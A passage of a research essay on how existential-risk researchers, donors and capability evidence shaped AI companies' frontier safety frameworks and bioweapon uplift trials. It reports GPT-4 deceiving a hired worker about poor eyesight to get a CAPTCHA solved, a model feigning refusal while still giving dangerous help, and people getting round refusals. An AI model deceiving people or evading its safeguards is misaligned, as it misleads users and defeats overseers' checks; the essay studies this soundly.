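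This is good evidence that the route existed, but much weaker evidence of how far the people who took it changed their employers, because all four places are outside the companies' own decision-making. A study of who argued for what inside OpenAI in 2022 would be more useful for judging that influence.

Other evidence suggests that a company hiring through personal contacts would have met mostly one kind of researcher. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship on 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two camps. But 51% of researchers with at least two papers had done work that matched the keywords for both safety and ethics. In *aog's Shortform*, a forum post, the pseudonymous writer aog describes the same clustering from inside, and places Anthropic, METR, the research group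 Redwood and the shared Berkeley office Constellation in a single scene.

Researchers who feared losing control of AI gained influence over research partly by building something useful. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Legg, Brown and two colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system from people's choices between pairs of its attempts. They wanted to give machines goals that are too hard to write down as a formula. OpenAI later used the technique to make ChatGPT helpful and to teach it to refuse offensive requests. It became the main tool that companies used against rude and biased output, which gave these researchers standing that pure critics would have lacked.

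They controlled only part of the research agenda. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 72% were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red teaming or alignment training. Catastrophic risks were almost absent. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) examined 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and considered which kinds of safety research the companies had their own incentives to pursue. It identified three neglected areas, including designing systems to be safe from the start. Safety research was evidently more likely to get done if it also improved a product.

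People from this network also wrote or enforced the policies. Two Anthropic co-founders, Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan, served as the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, overseeing its framework. Allan Dafoe, who helped announce Google DeepMind's framework, had earlier led an AI governance research centre that began inside Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

### Responsible scaling and how it spread

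Christiano left OpenAI and set up ARC in 2021. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, led its evaluation group, ARC Evals, which became the separate organisation METR in late 2023. Earlier that year the group had developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a developer promises to stop deploying or scaling up models if tests show that the models are becoming too capable for its protections.

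The idea was easy to accept because it was conditional. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects them in thirty years can sign the same promise, because the second person has to do almost nothing until tests show that a model is dangerous. By contrast, in March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, that asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That request made sense only to people who thought a halt was already justified.

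When Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy on September 19, 2023, it thanked ARC Evals for its help. A week later, ARC Evals published its own explanation of such policies. The British government then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its November summit at Bletchley Park, and put "responsible capability scaling" first in its list of good practices. OpenAI published its framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul summit in May 2024.

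The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They agreed to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies could choose which risks to cover, although ministers in Seoul named chemical and biological weapons in a separate statement.

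### Comparing the companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had founders and senior researchers who feared that AI could cause human extinction. Far fewer of the people in charge of AI at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon shared that fear. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called such fears "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had voiced the fear for years, but the company had few safety staff. This grouping is rough because there is no public count of how many employees at each company hold this fear.

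*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table shows these scores beside the publication dates and the threats that METR lists for each policy.

| Company | First framework | Threats covered by December 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | CBRN weapons, cyber, autonomous AI research | 34% |
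| OpenAI | December 2023 | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | CBRN weapons, cyber, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | 20% |
| Meta | February 2025 | Chemical and biological, cyber | 21% |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyber, advanced autonomy | 18% |
| Amazon | February 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyber, automated AI research | 18% |
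| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Malicious use including CBRN and cyber, loss of control | 16% |

The dates fit the influence account well. The three companies with worried founders published their frameworks first, and the other four published in the month of the Paris deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had known about the hazards since at least July 2023, when they signed the White House commitments on biological and cyber testing, but they wrote no framework until the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found the same clustering more widely, with over half of the frameworks announced in 2025.

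Stelling and colleagues name six companies, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, that promised a framework but had not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the strongest Chinese developers, neither signed the pledge nor published a framework. Their absence is hard to explain by rising capability alone, though they also work under a different government and their models were some way behind the best American ones.

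The scores support the influence account less strongly. The three early companies average 29% and the four late ones 18%, but Google DeepMind scores slightly below Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to Google DeepMind's wording, which leaves more to the company's discretion, and to Meta's more detailed description of how a catastrophe might happen. AI Lab Watch, which grades conduct and research as well as promises, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, which shows that a company's written commitments can differ from its safety work.

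xAI also shows that a founder's fear of AI does not reliably make a company cautious. Elon Musk had been warning about AI for over a decade when xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the report of test results it had promised. The model exceeded the cyber capability thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published that August, dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. The case that existential-risk concern influenced developers is stronger if it rests on staff with authority over testing and release.

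Meta is the most informative case because its leading scientist rejected the fears altogether. Its framework covers biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks but leaves out loss of control, which every other company in the table includes in some form. This roughly fits the idea that worried people started the practice and others then adopted the parts they found credible. Rising capability could also explain Meta's choice, since biology and hacking were the areas where models were showing measurable skill.

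Ideas also travelled in the other direction. Meta's framework covers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, "net new" (impossible or much harder without the model) and either instantaneous or irremediable. Two months later, OpenAI's revised framework used nearly the same criteria. These criteria exclude most present harms almost by definition. Hiring discrimination, for example, existed long before AI, and a court can often order a remedy. A company applying these criteria could therefore drop bias from its framework even if no one on its staff thought bias was unimportant.

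AI companies could choose other priorities, as Cohere did. Its framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. Cohere explicitly rejects self-replicating models as a risk category because it believes research on them lacks mature methods. It is an imperfect comparison because it sells mainly to businesses and its models are less capable than the leading ones.

### Why misuse got ahead of loss of control

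An obvious objection to the influence account is that founders such as Legg and Altman worried about machines that nobody could control, whereas the frameworks gave first place to people using AI to make a biological virus or break into a network. If fear of a runaway superintelligence shaped these policies, it is strange that they concentrate on terrorists and criminals.

AI developers turned to bioweapon risk partly because the people who brought concern about AI catastrophe into the companies already worried about engineered pandemics. Legg and Altman each mentioned one alongside AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book widely read among effective altruists, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in ten from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. The two dangers also overlapped. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky imagined an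 AI that emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and has the products mailed to an unwitting helper. In such a scenario, the AI would use its skill in biology to escape control, so testing for that skill is relevant whether the attacker is a person or the model itself.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023, made this connection explicit. Toby Shevlane of DeepMind wrote it with colleagues there and at other organisations, including Christiano and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, deception and help with weapons, and separately for a tendency to use them. The capability tests came first because they were easier to run. A biologist can judge whether a protocol would work, and an experimenter can measure how much a model helps people carry out a task. Testing whether a model would act against its developers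 is much harder, particularly if it might behave well because it is being watched.

Developers tested for loss of control from the start. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, ARC Evals examined whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself to other computers. In one exercise, the model persuaded a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to have poor eyesight, but it could not complete the whole task. Biology experts were already getting some accurate, expert-level answers from Anthropic's models. Those results gave companies something to act on, unlike the autonomy results, which were mostly a reason to test again later.

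In July 2023, Amodei told the US Senate that bias, misinformation and privacy were among the short-term risks, that misuse of biology was two or three years away, and that threats from autonomous systems were further off. On this view, misuse was the next danger, but the fear of losing control remained. The first safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind support this reading, since they all covered autonomy as well as misuse.

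Companies were much vaguer about how to prevent loss of control than about how to prevent misuse. To limit misuse, a company can filter questions, vet customers and close accounts. Stelling and colleagues found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry, with most companies describing research they hoped to do. A company that wanted a policy it could carry out in 2023 therefore had far more to write about biology than about loss of control, whatever its founders feared most.

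## How far did philanthropic money shape the agenda?

The network that spread fears of catastrophe to the AI companies depended on a few rich donors. The largest was Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that by 2023 it had made $330 million in grants to reduce extreme risks from AI. Donors funded the AI companies themselves, offices and think tanks that advised the US government, and research on whether AI could help people make biological weapons.

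### Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, at $10 million a year. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed this broader partnership instead, and wrote that the case for the grant depended on the chance to "play a role" in OpenAI's approach to safety. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano, who were both OpenAI researchers and advisers to the foundation.

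Donors rarely say openly that they are paying for influence. The announcement also listed what Karnofsky expected to argue for: research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research. Biological weapons and cyberattacks were not on the list. The foundation did name deliberate misuse as a risk, and it doubted OpenAI's early plan to distribute AI widely, partly because some breakthroughs might have to stay secret.

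The dates make it hard to credit Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board with the company's later change in priorities. VentureBeat reported that he left the board in 2021. While he served, OpenAI still put misinformation and spam first, and its Preparedness Framework came about two years after he left. He may have affected whom OpenAI hired or how seriously its leaders took safety, but outsiders can't measure that.

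Some people close to the foundation thought that OpenAI had gained more from the grant than the foundation had. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that OpenAI's real gain was the endorsement of a funder known for caring about safety. Campos and Schiff describe a later dispute over whether the money had sped up dangerous research. The foundation's defenders replied that without it OpenAI would have raised money slightly earlier or from someone else. If they are right, the grant changed little beyond getting the foundation a hearing at OpenAI. By late 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in the company, more than 400 times the size of the grant.

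Anthropic depended on such donors far more. It raised its first $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to research on existential risk (Anthropic, 2021). Moskovitz took part as a private investor, alongside Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then one of the best-known effective altruists, led a second round of $580 million. The investors Anthropic named in that round were Tallinn, Jim McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Bankman-Fried and two of his FTX associates, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. Some summaries credit Open Philanthropy with the investment, but neither it nor Moskovitz is on Anthropic's list.

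The two rounds raised $704 million for Anthropic, which had about 40 employees in 2022 and had not yet released a product. This is the best evidence that donors' money mattered, because Anthropic later wrote the first frontier safety framework. But its founders already feared catastrophe when the investors backed them. Bankman-Fried can hardly have shaped the framework, since FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, ten months before Anthropic published it. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, was better placed to shape it, as one of Anthropic's four board members in October 2023, but what he argued for there is not public. By that month, Anthropic was also attracting commercial investors, including Amazon, which had agreed to invest up to $4 billion.

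### Fellows and think tanks in Washington

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped to create. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI.

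Critics told Politico that this would draw Congress away from harms such as bias and misinformation. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest because the fellows' backer had ties to companies Congress might regulate. Open Philanthropy replied that it had no active role in choosing or placing fellows, and that neither it nor its funders sought profit. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

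Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes, and that its fellows' work included auditing AI tools for equity. Politico had found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but that applicants did not need any particular worldview. The document is evidence that the fellowship welcomed applicants with that interest, but not that it required them to share it.

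Horizon's later funding may be harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both organisations manage charitable accounts for donors, whose names need not appear in the filings.

Open Philanthropy's largest sums in Washington went to think tanks. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, moved to the Biden White House and then became head of RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US government for decades. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend as Matheny saw fit. He used it for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund, according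 to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. In May Open Philanthropy gave RAND a biosecurity grant, which Politico put at $10 million and Open Philanthropy now lists at $14 million. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, also from Open Philanthropy, lists another $10.5 million in October. The three grants that year total $26 million even with the lower biosecurity figure.

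Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, is the clearest case of people at an organisation that received philanthropic money helping to write a rule. The order required developers of powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial drafts, particularly for the section on safety. RAND's spokesperson said it had a smaller role, providing initial recommendations for some provisions.

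Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), later wrote to Matheny that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had given Congress. His letter is partisan and careless in places. It calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, although the money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. It also lists Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, though his term was due to end the previous December.

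Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND centre on biological threats, complained to VentureBeat that the reporting had a conspiratorial tone even though advising policymakers is RAND's job. Nevo also pointed out that the order's rules on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) had already appeared in the companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both testing whether their models could help with biological weapons by early 2023, so Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND that year came too late to start the practice, though they may have helped turn voluntary tests into something governments expected. Open Philanthropy's funding of CSET began earlier, and people from the centre were in the White House from 2021, so an earlier indirect influence is possible. The best-documented example of such influence concerns computer chips rather than pathogens.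 The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Matheny brought in CSET's Benjamin Buchanan, who then helped design limits on chip exports to China. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

### Who paid for the evidence on biology

A subtler worry is that donors paid for misleading evidence, which could have led even companies with no interest in lobbying to put biology first. The blogger 1a3orn made this accusation in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), after checking the citations on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper was about the dangers of open models, which anyone can download and modify.

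1a3orn looked for evidence on whether chatbots gave any uplift over other sources of information, and whether a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. Access to materials or the difficulty of production might matter far more. None of the sources provided good evidence. In the experiment that policy papers cited most, students without graduate training in science questioned chatbots about how someone might cause a pandemic. No other group tried the same task with a search engine, so the experiment could not show what the chatbots had added. A later experiment by an overlapping team also lacked this comparison. 1a3orn considered Anthropic's findings the best evidence available, even though Anthropic had withheld the data.

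Much of this literature also had the same funder, Open Philanthropy. It had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, a biosecurity group that employed two of the first experiment's authors, and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. It had also given $77,000 to someone whose review the policy paper cited. 1a3orn saw two possible explanations for the missing control groups. Either the foundation sincerely wanted an answer and the omission was an oversight, or it had paid for research just good enough to cite in a paper whose conclusion was already decided.

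Several people who replied on LessWrong accepted the criticism of the experiments but thought 1a3orn had misread the policy paper, which did not propose banning existing open models. According to a footnote, the paper did not claim that those models were already too risky, only that developers should assess each model and be willing to keep it closed if the risks outweighed the benefits.

A co-author of the second experiment also replied, agreeing that a search-engine group would have made the study much more rigorous, and that it could not show that current open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts. But the co-author stood by the warning that future models could act as cheap expert tutors. 1a3orn doubted that this would matter much, because nearly everything such a tutor explains has an innocent use, and an attacker could ask a closed model the same things without revealing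 the purpose.

The author also said that the team had considered a search-engine group beforehand and decided against it, so the omission wasn't an oversight. That doesn't show that the funder influenced the decision. Researchers who already expect future models to be dangerous may not see the point of a careful comparison with Google today, whoever funds them.

Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, also found too little evidence that language models increased the risk, especially compared with a search engine. Biosecurity specialists told Matsakis that growing and spreading a pathogen takes hands-on skill that a chatbot can't supply. AI researchers who were worried about the risk seldom mentioned this objection. Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific disagreed, having been surprised by how capable the models were. His firm had tested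 Anthropic's chatbot, so his alarm came from direct experience with the models, but Anthropic had paid for the work.

Open Philanthropy's funding does not appear to have depended on alarming conclusions. A RAND study found that the models available at the time did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. Berger and Oehlsen, leaders of the foundation, noted in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it had funded the groups behind both this study and a more alarming one. The foundation kept funding RAND afterwards, giving $6 million some time after July 2024 and another $2.5 million in May 2025, listed in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. It also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that challenged its own views on AI risk.

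This makes it unlikely that grants came with required findings. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a reassuring result about current models does not dispel fears about future ones. A small group that depends on one donor may also be more cautious about disappointing that donor than RAND, which had a long-established reputation and rules against interference by funders.

The foundation influenced which questions researchers studied, and said so. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that it concentrates on the highest-stakes risks, often finds proposed rules on smaller-scale harms too restrictive, and is usually sceptical of regulation that would do little about the worst cases. According to Campos and Schiff, it funded training for young researchers, paid for conferences and helped start new organisations. A researcher who wanted to know whether chatbots could help cause a pandemic therefore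 had a willing funder, whatever the answer turned out to be. This could make biological risk more prominent without anyone distorting a result. The effect would also be hard to detect by checking individual papers, because they don't show which studies were never proposed or funded.

### Money from the AI companies

By 2026, wealth from AI companies was also flowing into philanthropy. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. That same year, Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer has a personal interest in Anthropic's profits, but his charity will have more to give away if the company does well.

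The OpenAI Foundation granted SecureBio $17.2 million, more than four times the $4 million that Open Philanthropy had given it in November 2024 to cover three years of general costs. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and the two have almost identical boards. SecureBio will use the foundation's money to find unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs, and aims to cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three.

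SecureBio also tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological danger. It says that only its detection division may spend the grant, that the testing team has separate leadership and budgets, and that the grant places no limits on what anyone there may publish. Some evidence suggests that the separation works. In April 2026, while the grant was still undecided, the testers published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They found that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then gave the same help by solving a closely related problem. OpenAI had paid for that evaluation, as companies usually do when SecureBio tests their models.

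A group like SecureBio has reason to avoid offending the companies that pay for its tests, but its detection work is easier to fund if AI looks dangerous. SecureBio's announcement of the grant cited its own finding that leading models now outscore every human expert it has tested in that expert's own field. The finding may well be correct, but SecureBio had something to gain from it.

SecureBio would also struggle to avoid all such money. The head of its detection division estimated that turning down OpenAI-linked funds would have delayed the work by about six months. Turning down everything connected to AI companies, including donations from Anthropic employees and grants from Coefficient Giving, would have made it extremely hard to raise enough. OpenAI has said its foundation will also support independent testing of AI models, so more evaluators may soon face the same choice. An evaluator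 with other funders would still need the companies' permission to test a model before release, and the companies decide how long the tests last and whether to switch off the safeguards.

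## Could rising model capability explain the change by itself?

If rising capability alone explains the change, developers would have turned to bioweapon and cyber risk even without worried founders or rich donors. The test results should then have come before the policies and been alarming enough to explain them.

### What Anthropic knew in 2023

Much of Anthropic's early evidence on biology came from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm that began working with AI developers in February 2023. Casagrande (2023) described the work to a Senate forum that December in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*. After Anthropic approached the firm, Gryphon's specialists wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. They asked each question at least ten times because a model's answers can vary. The models often made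 mistakes or invented facts, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. One specialist, who had done postdoctoral research on a virus that could cause a pandemic, found that the models could solve common laboratory problems with that virus about as well as a postdoctoral researcher.

With the developers' help, Gryphon also asked more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, of versions that imitated models from several months or a year earlier. These versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that a study in 2022 would probably have found a low risk, because that year's models did not understand scientific concepts. He thought that models that could truly help an attacker might already be available by 2024.

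This nearly fits the capability explanation, under which the danger was absent under the old priorities and visible when they changed. But Gryphon had measured whether the models knew the answers, which an attacker might also have found in a library. Casagrande acknowledged this and said that nobody had yet run a large enough experiment to show how much the models added.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senators in July 2023 that current models could fill in some of the harder steps in making a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably" (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He thought there was a substantial risk that in two to three years models would be able to fill in all of them, unless developers added safeguards.

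The forecast rested on three growth rates. The number of chips used to train a model was rising two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training algorithms was roughly doubling every year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, which comes to about 32 times over two years at the slow rate and 8,000 times over three years at the fast rate.

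No formula converts 32 or 8,000 times as much effective computing power into a given skill in virology. To predict that skill, Amodei could rely only on the improvement that Anthropic and its experts had seen from one model to the next. That improvement was evidence, but two or three data points are weak support for a forecast. A model might also learn every published fact about a virus and still be unable to guide a beginner through an experiment.

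### The first controlled trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, January 2024) measured uplift with twelve teams of three people playing attackers. The four scenarios included a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. Teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write a plan. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

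Each plan received one score for biology and one for operations, meaning the practical side of an attack. RAND combined them as a geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

The formula penalises lopsided plans. A plan that scores 3 for both biology and operations gets 3 overall, while a plan that scores 5 for one and 1 for the other gets 2.2, though both have an ordinary average of 3.

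Experts' ratings averaged 3.30 for plans from teams with AI and 3.52 for plans from teams without it. The difference had a p-value of 0.64, so if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 64% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if that figure is below 5%. The experts rated none of the plans satisfactory, with or without AI.

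Casagrande, whose firm had worked on the study, had given senators a different impression a month earlier, saying that teams with AI had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, though not the scientific side. RAND's final figures suggest this came from teams with one of the two models, which scored 0.88 points higher on operations than teams with only the internet, and 0.50 points lower on biology. But each group had only four teams, and the operational difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Casagrande called the finding preliminary, so he may have been using earlier scores, or meant "significantly" in the everyday sense. He and RAND agreed that the models had not clearly helped with the science.

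The study could easily have missed a modest effect. Mouton and colleagues calculated that it could detect a difference of about one point, and that confirming a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. The models also still had their safeguards, and one refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. RAND added a team skilled at getting round refusals, and it achieved the highest score. But that team succeeded mainly by carefully reading scientific papers. Fewer experts also scored its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores.

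At the end of the same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a trial with 100 people. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to a random half of each group, and the biologists' version did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone worked alone on five written tasks in one session of up to five hours.

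Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher. Both groups also gave slightly more complete answers but worked no faster. None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

That verdict depended partly on a statistical choice. Twenty comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, should produce about one false alarm, so OpenAI applied a correction that set a stricter standard. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that critics questioned the correction and that the results would have been significant without it. Walsh also noted that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later correct ones, which could have hidden some of the help they received.

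These early findings were less independent than they look, because one firm, Gryphon, worked on all three. It tested Anthropic's models, collaborated with RAND and supplied two of RAND's eight scorers, and wrote and graded OpenAI's tasks. If Gryphon was wrong about which knowledge attackers lack, all three pieces of work could contain the same mistake.

### Novices at the bench and at the screen

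The early trials tested written plans, and many biologists doubted that a good plan would get a beginner far in a laboratory. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people doing basic laboratory work. It found no uplift from AI, but the participants without AI did surprisingly well, which suggested that practical skill might be less of a barrier than the sceptics thought.

Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology.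 The rest had only the internet, and nobody taught either group how to do the work.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect on completion. The people with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without it. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. The people with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

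Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, though it may not have helped at all, and it is unlikely to have tripled the chance of success. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Novices gained far more from AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people for SecureBio and Scale AI on eight sets of hard biology problems. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers with and without AI. Accuracy itself was roughly three and a half times as high with AI.

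Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four problem sets that both groups attempted. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which means the novices were not using them as effectively as they could have. But the samples were small, with only ten people working on the written and multiple-choice problems, and everyone knew whether they had AI. On a virology task where Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, people with AI did no better than people without it, so some of the uplift on other tasks may have come from finding the right source.

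The usual explanation for the gap between what models can do on screen and what novices achieve with them in the lab is tacit knowledge, the skill people gain only through practice. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, argue that the models also gave bad advice. They and other researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the notebooks and AI conversations from Active Site's trial. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set before joining them together. Active Site had counted 56 participants with AI as requesting the right pieces, but only 12 of them finished the task, which made poor lab technique look like the main problem.

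Many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and later used them. Only 29 people had both a combination and a method that could have worked in their final attempts. Twelve succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 and 21% of the 56. People who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, so correct advice might not have raised everyone else's success rate to 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly worded questions. The researchers think a new trial could find more uplift.

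### From novices to experts

Anthropic drew more worrying conclusions from its own tests. In 2025 it gave small groups up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet and made far fewer critical mistakes. When it released Opus 4 that May, Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training build such a weapon, and it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. The company had not shown that anyone could build a weapon with the model's help, but its policy required the safeguards if it could not rule that out.

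According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by September 2026 Anthropic was treating several of its models as able to give such people significant help with known weapons. It had moved on to testing whether a model could replace experts or speed up their work.

Anthropic had run two trials of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview in April. *Section 2*, a summary of the results, reports that participants who planned virology work with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for those who used Claude Opus 4.6. Users of the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, so a newer model was not always more helpful. In the other trial, which concerned catastrophic scenarios, graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed.

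In August, Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5 could beat experts at some very complex biological tasks and could give an attacker "significant uplift". This is the company's strongest conclusion and the hardest for outsiders to check. At launch, the model's filters had blocked almost all biology questions. MCNAIR urged Anthropic to run more tests with people and to have independent third parties assess the risk.

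Trials cannot show whether anyone who could misuse a model wants to. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) offers some evidence. It describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons, including work on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, since the same research can help people make vaccines or spot a dangerous natural strain.

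The cases show that people doing risky virology want help from the best American models and will evade restrictions to get it. They are weaker evidence that the models made these people more capable. Anthropic's filters confined the bird flu researcher to its weakest models, and none of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos. Anthropic also wrote that its 2025 models had been "well below" the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer give that assurance about its current models.

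### Cyberattacks

In 2023 the evidence on cyberattacks was even weaker than the evidence on biology. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, the model could draft phishing emails and explain some security flaws, but was no better than existing tools at breaking into systems. Amodei told the Senate only that Anthropic suspected cyber misuse might be possible. Yet both companies included cyberattacks in their model-testing plans that year.

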